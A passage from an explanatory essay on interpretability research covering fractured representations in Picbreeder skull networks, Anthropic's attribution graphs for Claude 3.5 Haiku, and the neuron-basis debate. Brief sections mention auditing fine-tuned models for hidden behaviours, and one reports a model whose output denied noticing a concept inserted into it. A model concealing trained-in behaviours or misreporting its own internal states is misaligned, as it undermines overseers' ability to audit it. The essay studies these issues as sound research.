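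A network that sees 100 positions can use another method. It can work out the ellipse on which they lie and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for forces and for measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the share of variation that the probes explained:

| Positions visible to the network | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
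| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first network's method resembles Newton's, and the second's resembles Kepler's. The second network made more accurate long-range predictions because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. A developer who chose between them by test score would therefore pick the network that encodes the force less precisely.

The design of the original experiment makes this less surprising. Vafa's team left out the forces between planets, so every planet moved on an exact ellipse. Kepler's method could predict all of the training data, and nothing in the loss favoured Newton's.

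The reply shows that transformers can represent gravitational force, so the original failure does not reveal a general limit of the architecture. But Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning, so the reply does not show that the improved networks would pass Vafa's test. Their task was also easier, because the strength of the sun's gravity was the same in every orbit and the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

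The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that the key is a few simple assumptions, rather than more data or larger models. But the researchers knew two positions would be enough because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Developers who train a network on ordinary text have no comparable law from which to work out which restrictions would lead to the right structure.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

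Many different computations can predict orbits, and a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to examine them all. In their position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image.

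Researchers can use the same procedure to show what each neuron does, by recording its activation at every pixel and displaying the results as another image. Some neurons use functions that make regular patterns easy to draw. For example, the function 2e^(−x²) − 1 gives about 0.56 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the image for a later neuron that uses only this function's output will also be symmetrical.

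One of the skull networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images from 2008 until about 2016. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The software made small random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes combined them, and displayed 15 offspring. Users could publish their favourites for others to continue breeding. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Nobody set out to breed a skull, but its ancestors became symmetrical early on and later developed something like a face.

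Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' images looked identical.

The networks were very different inside. The Picbreeder network used only 24 distinct patterns. Most were symmetrical, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns and did not produce a symmetrical image until its final layer.

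The researchers then ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight across a range of values, kept the others fixed and redrew the image each time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole image. The paper shows selected examples, but the team published all the sweeps. They found similar differences with images of a butterfly and an apple.

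Kumar's team calls the structure of the trained network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate pieces for something it could represent once, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. In the trained apple network, one weight changes both the apple's size and its stem. A unified factored representation represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate, as in the Picbreeder apple, where a single weight swings the stem from side to side.

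The team checked two technical objections. Networks with only ReLUs also looked disorganised, which suggests that the trained network's unusual mix of functions was not the cause. The difference also remained when the researchers looked at combinations of neurons, in case the trained network's regularities lay there rather than in individual neurons, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

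Testing networks with weight sweeps favours those from Picbreeder. The site's software produced offspring by changing weights at random, and users kept the ones they liked. If most small changes had ruined an image, users would have had little reason to keep breeding it. The process therefore tended to select networks that change in pleasing ways, whereas the loss in gradient descent measured only how closely the output matched the finished skull. This helps explain the difference, but the main result still holds, since two networks can have the same output at every pixel and respond very differently when their weights change.

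### From one skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference matters because learning consists of changes to the weights. Further training can easily produce new faces if small changes preserve a face's symmetry, but if almost every change breaks the symmetry, training also has to restore it. They expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new tasks, at generalising where data is scarce and at creative work, since inventing a new kind of face requires representing the features that faces share. They based this prediction on the sweeps and did not train the two skull networks on a second task.

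Results from one image are also weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens. Learning that skulls in general are symmetrical does not help a network reproduce a single skull. If it had to draw thousands of different skulls, one shared method might be the easiest way to reduce the loss. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data, a different architecture or a process like grokking might unify a fractured network. But they point out that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where people most want AI to have new ideas.

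Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. When they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it wrongly answered 10. GPT-4, its successor, answered both correctly. The researchers note that GPT-4 might have learned a single method of addition or just more special cases.

This makes the hypothesis hard to test from outputs alone, because consistent answers would not count against it, even though an inconsistent one would support it. Kumar's team also cites the bags of heuristics in arithmetic and Othello, although researchers still dispute how far those networks lack an algorithm.

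Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether gradient descent could produce a more regular structure. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on the skull paper. They trained a second network alongside the first to compress each neuron's pattern of activation into two numbers and then rebuild it. Since regular patterns are easier to compress, the researchers added the rebuilding error to the first network's loss:

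total loss = error on the task + λ × rebuilding error

The number λ sets the strength of the added pressure. The resulting butterfly networks had visibly more symmetrical patterns, though the results varied with the random starting weights. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

The method also accelerated grokking in division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a transformer typically needed 98,000 steps to generalise. The fastest version of the method, which acted on the attention weights, reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, it reduced the steps from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never generalised. Each step takes more computation because the method also trains a second network.

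As with the orbits, changing the training set-up changed the internal structure, so gradient descent does not always produce fracture, at least in small networks. In a 2011 experiment, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, without people selecting images along the way. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target may matter more than the search method.

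The evidence for large models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues note that language models represent days of the week and colours in regular shapes, which fits a unified representation. But one study found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well when researchers changed a prompt without changing its meaning. Sheppard's team suggests that models may have unified representations of topics common in their training data and fractured representations of rare ones. Nobody has developed a measure that could settle this for a large model.

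### AI agents as breeders

If breeding without a fixed target produces better-organised networks, AI agents might be able to do the breeding. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which can process images and text. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions. In each session, an agent either started from scratch or chose an image from a sample of 100 in the shared archive. It then selected parents for 20 generations, without a target image, before publishing one image and giving it a title. Other agents rated the results.

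The agents tended to return to the same images and make small variations on them. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then a frog and then a car. A comparable lineage from the agents went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car.

Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities, including one that looked for the red of terracotta clay, increased the variety of the images. The resulting archive scored 0.734 on a measure of how widely the images differed in meaning, compared with 0.730 for the human archive. Choosing at random scored 0.692, only 0.038 below the human archive, so the measure barely separates random choice from human work. With many personalities, 10 to 20 percent of the images were dense patterns that people could not recognise as anything. Different agents may have interpreted these patterns differently, and Earle and colleagues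 compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses.

The agents also produced a skull image. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the research, reports that this skull changed smoothly when researchers altered its network. It was less fractured than the skull produced by gradient descent, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull. This suggests that the advantages of open-ended breeding do not depend entirely on human users. But the comparison was qualitative and covered only three networks, so it cannot show whether the differences came from the agents' choices, the way the networks grow, or chance.

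### Performance on new tasks

Two networks can both score perfectly and still differ in how they learn. The two skull networks give the same output for every pixel, yet the same kind of adjustment produces a wink in one and a distorted image in the other. In the orbit experiments, a network that represents ellipses and one that represents forces can both predict ordinary orbits. If a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, a method based on ellipses would no longer fit, while one based on forces could in principle include the new pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces would handle such unfamiliar cases better.

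Vafa and colleagues did test new tasks in Othello. They fine-tuned networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. The pretrained transformer did much better than one that started from random weights:

| Task | Random weights (% correct) | Pretrained (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4 | 95.6 |
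| Top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Edges | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Pretraining had clearly taught the transformer something useful about the board, even though it had not improved either of its probe scores.

The team reports that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, but gives the correlations without a plus or minus sign. Their combined score is the first probe score divided by one minus the second. Applying that formula to the published figures for all ten networks gives negative correlations with accuracy, of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 on the three tasks, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. Much of this comes from one untrained network with an extreme score, so the figures do not show that a good probe score is harmful. But they do not support using the score to predict how well a network will learn a new task. How often a network chose legal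 moves would not have been a better guide. All five pretrained networks almost always chose a legal move, yet their accuracy at judging which colour had more discs ranged from 79 to 97 percent.

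## Claude 3.5 Haiku: what its developer could trace, and the dispute over single neurons

Networks with the same outputs can work in different ways, so a developer cannot learn how its network reaches an answer just by testing the outputs. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time and the one that adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku.

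The method gave useful results on a minority of prompts. It also rested on the common assumption that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. Several research groups disputed that assumption in 2026.

### A copy built from readable parts

The researchers expected most of Haiku's neurons to be polysemantic, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and computes what that layer would output, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one point in a model. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For example, the imitated output of layer 3 is the sum of what the features in layers 1, 2 and 3 add to it.

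Training penalised both errors in the imitation and the use of many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but typically only around a hundred were active at any one position in a text. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best one they had built for a smaller, 18-layer model, using tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The copy's top choice matched the original's only half the time.

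The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the copy's, so that the copy's final scores match Haiku's exactly. Nobody can interpret an error term, but its size shows how much the features missed. The researchers also freeze attention by recording how strongly each position drew on earlier ones and holding those values fixed. They do the same with the factors that rescale vectors between layers.

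With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

A feature's input is the sum of all such contributions. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 1.2 and 0.6, so "Texas" provides two thirds of the input.

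An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each arrow represents one contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand.

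The graph describes the copy, which could reach the right answer through different steps from Haiku's. To check the graph, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in Haiku itself and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects. The way they intervene guarantees some agreement with the graph inside the model, so they rely most on changes in the final output.

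### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised that sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph contains this intermediate step. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin".

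The interventions on Haiku supported this account:

| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives a completion that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the California features from a prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but the new features had to be stronger, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

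The graph also contains a shortcut, in which some "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly. The two routes normally promote the same answer. In the California test, the prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut presumably still promoted "Austin", but the altered two-step route outweighed it. Haiku may have learned no shortcut for a less familiar city, and would then have to rely on the two-step route.

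### A rhyme chosen before the line

The researchers also gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the team had set out to show that the model does not plan ahead. They expected it to improvise until the last word and only then choose one that rhymed and made sense.

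Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at any other position they tried. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

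In a random sample of 25 poems, the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. In a poem about a chatbot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The intervention can control the ending, but it doesn't show how often Haiku plans without intervention. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or Haiku may not have planned.

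These features suggest that the best way to predict the next token sometimes involves a word several tokens away, which is hard to guess from the training objective alone.

### Features that work in several languages

Haiku can name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found that prompts in the three languages activate many of the same features for smallness, oppositeness and largeness, while separate features track the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

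The researchers could change the operation, the word or the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it produced the opposite of "hot". The synonym features had to be about four times their natural strength before the answer changed, so the graph probably left out parts of the circuit. One known omission is that the features for opposites influence the answer partly by changing attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

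To test whether this sharing is common, the team recorded which features were active on paragraphs about many topics and on their translations. Features in the middle layers overlapped far more between translations than between unrelated paragraphs. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This fits the idea that larger models form more general representations, but the comparison covers only two models. Haiku also does not treat languages equally, since English acts as the default for output.

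Haiku also reuses features for arithmetic. The feature that combines last digits of 6 and 9 in sums is also active in some academic citations. For example, if a journal's volumes count from 1959, the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, Haiku predicted 1998. A developer training a model on citations and sums would have little reason to expect them to share a mechanism.

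### Several routes to one answer

One medical prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. Asked for one more symptom to check, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active and promoted the answer. When researchers suppressed those features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders also represented in the graph.

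In another prompt, a man has fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the listed symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, also promoted "chest pain", but almost nothing in the prompt accounted for their activity. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other. They write that Haiku generally seems to use many heuristics in parallel in such cases, some more clinically sound than others.

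The researchers found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku reached "basketball" through features for Jordan and through more general features that promote the name of any sport. This resembles the overlapping rules for arithmetic, but the parts are often more abstract, and some form real sequences of steps. Neither "algorithm" nor "bag of heuristics" describes the whole process behind even one short answer very well.

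Features can also explain why Haiku sometimes makes things up. In a conversation, features that mean roughly "can't answer" are active by default, and "known answer" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. Haiku therefore answers the question about Jordan but declines to guess the sport of an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it invented a sport for Batkin. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model could not retrieve a correct title. If this account is right, such inventions should be most common for names that are familiar to a model but about which it has little information.

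Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only with activity well above natural levels.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure is not an estimate for everything Haiku does. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and even in those cases the explanations cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

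The graphs do not show why attention heads move particular information. In a test with the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", the smaller model correctly completed the abbreviation "NDAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by directing attention. Large error terms can also interrupt a path, because no arrows lead into them.

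The time this analysis takes is another obstacle. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues also write that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the important computation.

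Attribution graphs reveal little about how the mechanisms developed, since they describe a finished model. The study of refusals provides some indirect evidence. Features for particular dangers, such as hacking, respond mostly to ordinary text and feed into features for harmful requests, which respond mostly in conversations. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The team suggests that a model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining and that later fine-tuning connects them to a general tendency to refuse. This is plausible, but a transcoder trained without conversations might miss features that are rarely active outside them.

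Another experiment used a version of Claude that its developers had trained to recommend chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features for the general goal behind this training contributed weakly to the answer, while features for herbs and other ordinary cooking topics contributed more strongly. Training had produced the habit through at least two mechanisms that nobody had specified.

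### The case for replacing neurons, and its problems

Researchers had good reasons to replace neurons with learned features. In early work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, a well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. As Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), a 2023 study of a small language model rated how well people could explain each neuron, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In an OpenAI project the same year, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Features from sparse autoencoders did better on automated tests of interpretability, which seemed to confirm that superposition had mixed unrelated concepts together in single neurons.

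But a neat feature does not necessarily reflect anything a network has learned. In 2025 researchers applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. On the usual overall scores, the results were often indistinguishable from those for trained transformers. The researchers found that some features in trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the scores did not show which ones. The scores may be similar because text already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders detect, and a random network preserves much of it. Even an untrained transformer receives a different vector for each word, so a feature for a single word may be easy to interpret even though the network has learned nothing.

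The features also leave out a good deal of activity that evidently matters to a model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activity at a single layer of a language model with a reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. Predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion from lost accuracy to computing power is uncertain, and later methods may do better.

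Both problems apply to particular tools. They don't show that neurons are any better, which requires a direct comparison.

### The Dallas circuit in single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that earlier tests put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then uses its output weights to mix them into one vector. Earlier studies compared learned features with the individual numbers in that vector. When Arora's team used the activations instead, they found circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

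Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it.

They then repeated the Dallas case with a version of the model tuned for conversation. A program selected 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups much like those in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

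A different model and a different method therefore produced a similar explanation, which is good evidence that the two-step route is real. But the team knew from the Haiku study which groups to look for. The 23 neurons are also less than a tenth of those the program selected, so most of the circuit remains undescribed.

### "Already clean"

Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked on the early studies of InceptionV1, argues that the field misread its most famous examples, such as the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on Cammarata's essay and the reactions to it, describes the new explanation that this neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

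Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after architectural changes of a kind now common, with the same network size and training data. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, for example.

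Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron's activity in such models can be positive or negative, and each side is a pole. About 7 percent of poles have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. Some apparently unrelated functions have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

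The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activity, and advises against treating it as precise. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Those topics are clearly related, but a broad enough definition of "related" could make almost any neuron seem to have just one job.

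Some of Cammarata's colleagues tested more measurable claims. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in its expert layers to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison because random text rarely concerns the neuron's topic.

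A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activity token by token. The simulation repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most such a repair could achieve, so the descriptions capture something the model uses. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

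Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied what each neuron adds to the model's vector as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

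One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of a biblical Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call this neuron polysemantic, because the topics have nothing in common, but its output has a simple description. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John".

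The example also shows that a neuron may write one concept at a time and still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions, which the figure of 1 percent does not measure. A developer still has to understand the earlier parts of the circuit to predict when the neuron will write "John". Facts pose a similar difficulty. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, even though most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to that fact.

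In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons, which can be used without further training, generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

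### How much the evidence settles

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the vector that passes from layer to layer but not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, while the 32 MLP layers have nearly 460,000 neurons that all read from it and write to it. The vector therefore needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, the pentagon of features found in toy networks was a reasonable model of the vector but a misleading one of the neurons.

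Other researchers doubt that the new results make models much easier to understand. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because labelling a part is much easier than explaining how the whole model uses it.

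The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether Goodfire's result about weak activations holds in other models. For 23 open models, it measured how many neurons have to stay on for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of models without experts:

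| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts show that a larger model can become sparser in relative terms while the amount to explain keeps growing. They do not contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, which the group has not yet tested.

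A forum post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the separate objection that a description of a neuron may work on familiar text but fail on unusual inputs, just as a rule for recognising elephants by texture fails on a picture with the wrong texture. The post argues that developers should test descriptions on inputs such as nonsense, attempts to get round safety training, and patterns introduced for the first time in the prompt, because they most need explanations for unexpected behaviour.

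### Why labels for the parts are not enough

Even if every neuron in a model had an accurate one-line description, a developer would still need to know how the neurons affect one another. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs. Many of those pairs have no important connection, but the developer would have to find out which do, and the answer changes from prompt to prompt because attention carries different information each time.

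Even for a task as simple as subject and verb agreement, Arora's team needed about 100,000 links among the 1,000 most important neurons to preserve just over 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb. They write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since worked on software that groups neurons and describes the groups. Like Anthropic's graphs, their method holds attention fixed, so it does not explain why the model moved information from one position to another.

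The effect of a part also depends on what else is active. When Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for "4 + 5" push it towards answering 9. Other features indicate that the calculation isn't finished, and when these are active, the "4 + 5" features also feed a path that leads to the correct answer, 27. Someone who knew only the label of the "4 + 5" features could not predict which effect would be stronger.

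This problem has already come up in research on addition. Nikankin and colleagues labeled most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B, but the labels did not settle whether the model adds with an algorithm or a bag of heuristics.

### Newer and larger models

Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. In a joint commentary, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, where mechanisms also emerge without a designer. Cammarata reports that neurons look similarly readable in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a later paper. Finding readable neurons in models that large would be important, but it would not be the same as tracing a circuit.

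Anthropic's more recent work on Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), describes a technique for reading the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including some that never appear in its answer. The researchers changed these concepts to test their role in the model's reasoning. They found that a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies the concepts. The technique does not lay out that processing step by step, which an attribution graph tries to do.

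Pranav Viswanath, an independent commenter on the work, quotes Anthropic as saying that the part it can read this way accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. To study the rest, Viswanath used another model, Llama-70B, splitting the activity for a concept into a readable part and a remainder and inserting each into the model. Viswanath found that the remainder had an effect even though the model's output denied noticing it.

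## GPT-4: a predictable loss and less predictable abilities

Before training a larger network, a developer wants to know what it will be able to do. OpenAI tried to forecast this for GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. The training run was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way and extrapolated from their results.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal company code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, or compute. The code was not in the training data, and OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results.

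OpenAI also forecast an ability, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the company fitted the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

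This method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method could therefore forecast how much GPT-4 would improve on problems that small models sometimes solved, but not whether GPT-4 would gain an ability they lacked.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend among smaller models went in the wrong direction. In this task, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. For example, a bet with a 10 percent chance of winning $50 and a 90 percent chance of losing $100 has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −$85, so taking it was a mistake even if the person happened to win. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the task is difficult because the prompt begins with examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. Those examples fit two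 rules, "was the expected value positive?" and "did the person win?", but the rules give different answers to the final question.

Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones, perhaps because they followed the misleading pattern more consistently. GPT-4 reversed the trend, although extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI acknowledged, "Certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

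### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the amount of compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan's team measured an exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights. Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, for small and large models alike, as long as there is enough training text.

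Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the common approximation C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

For GPT-4's loss, OpenAI used the formula

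L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In an invented example with a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 2, the losses are:

| Compute (arbitrary units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
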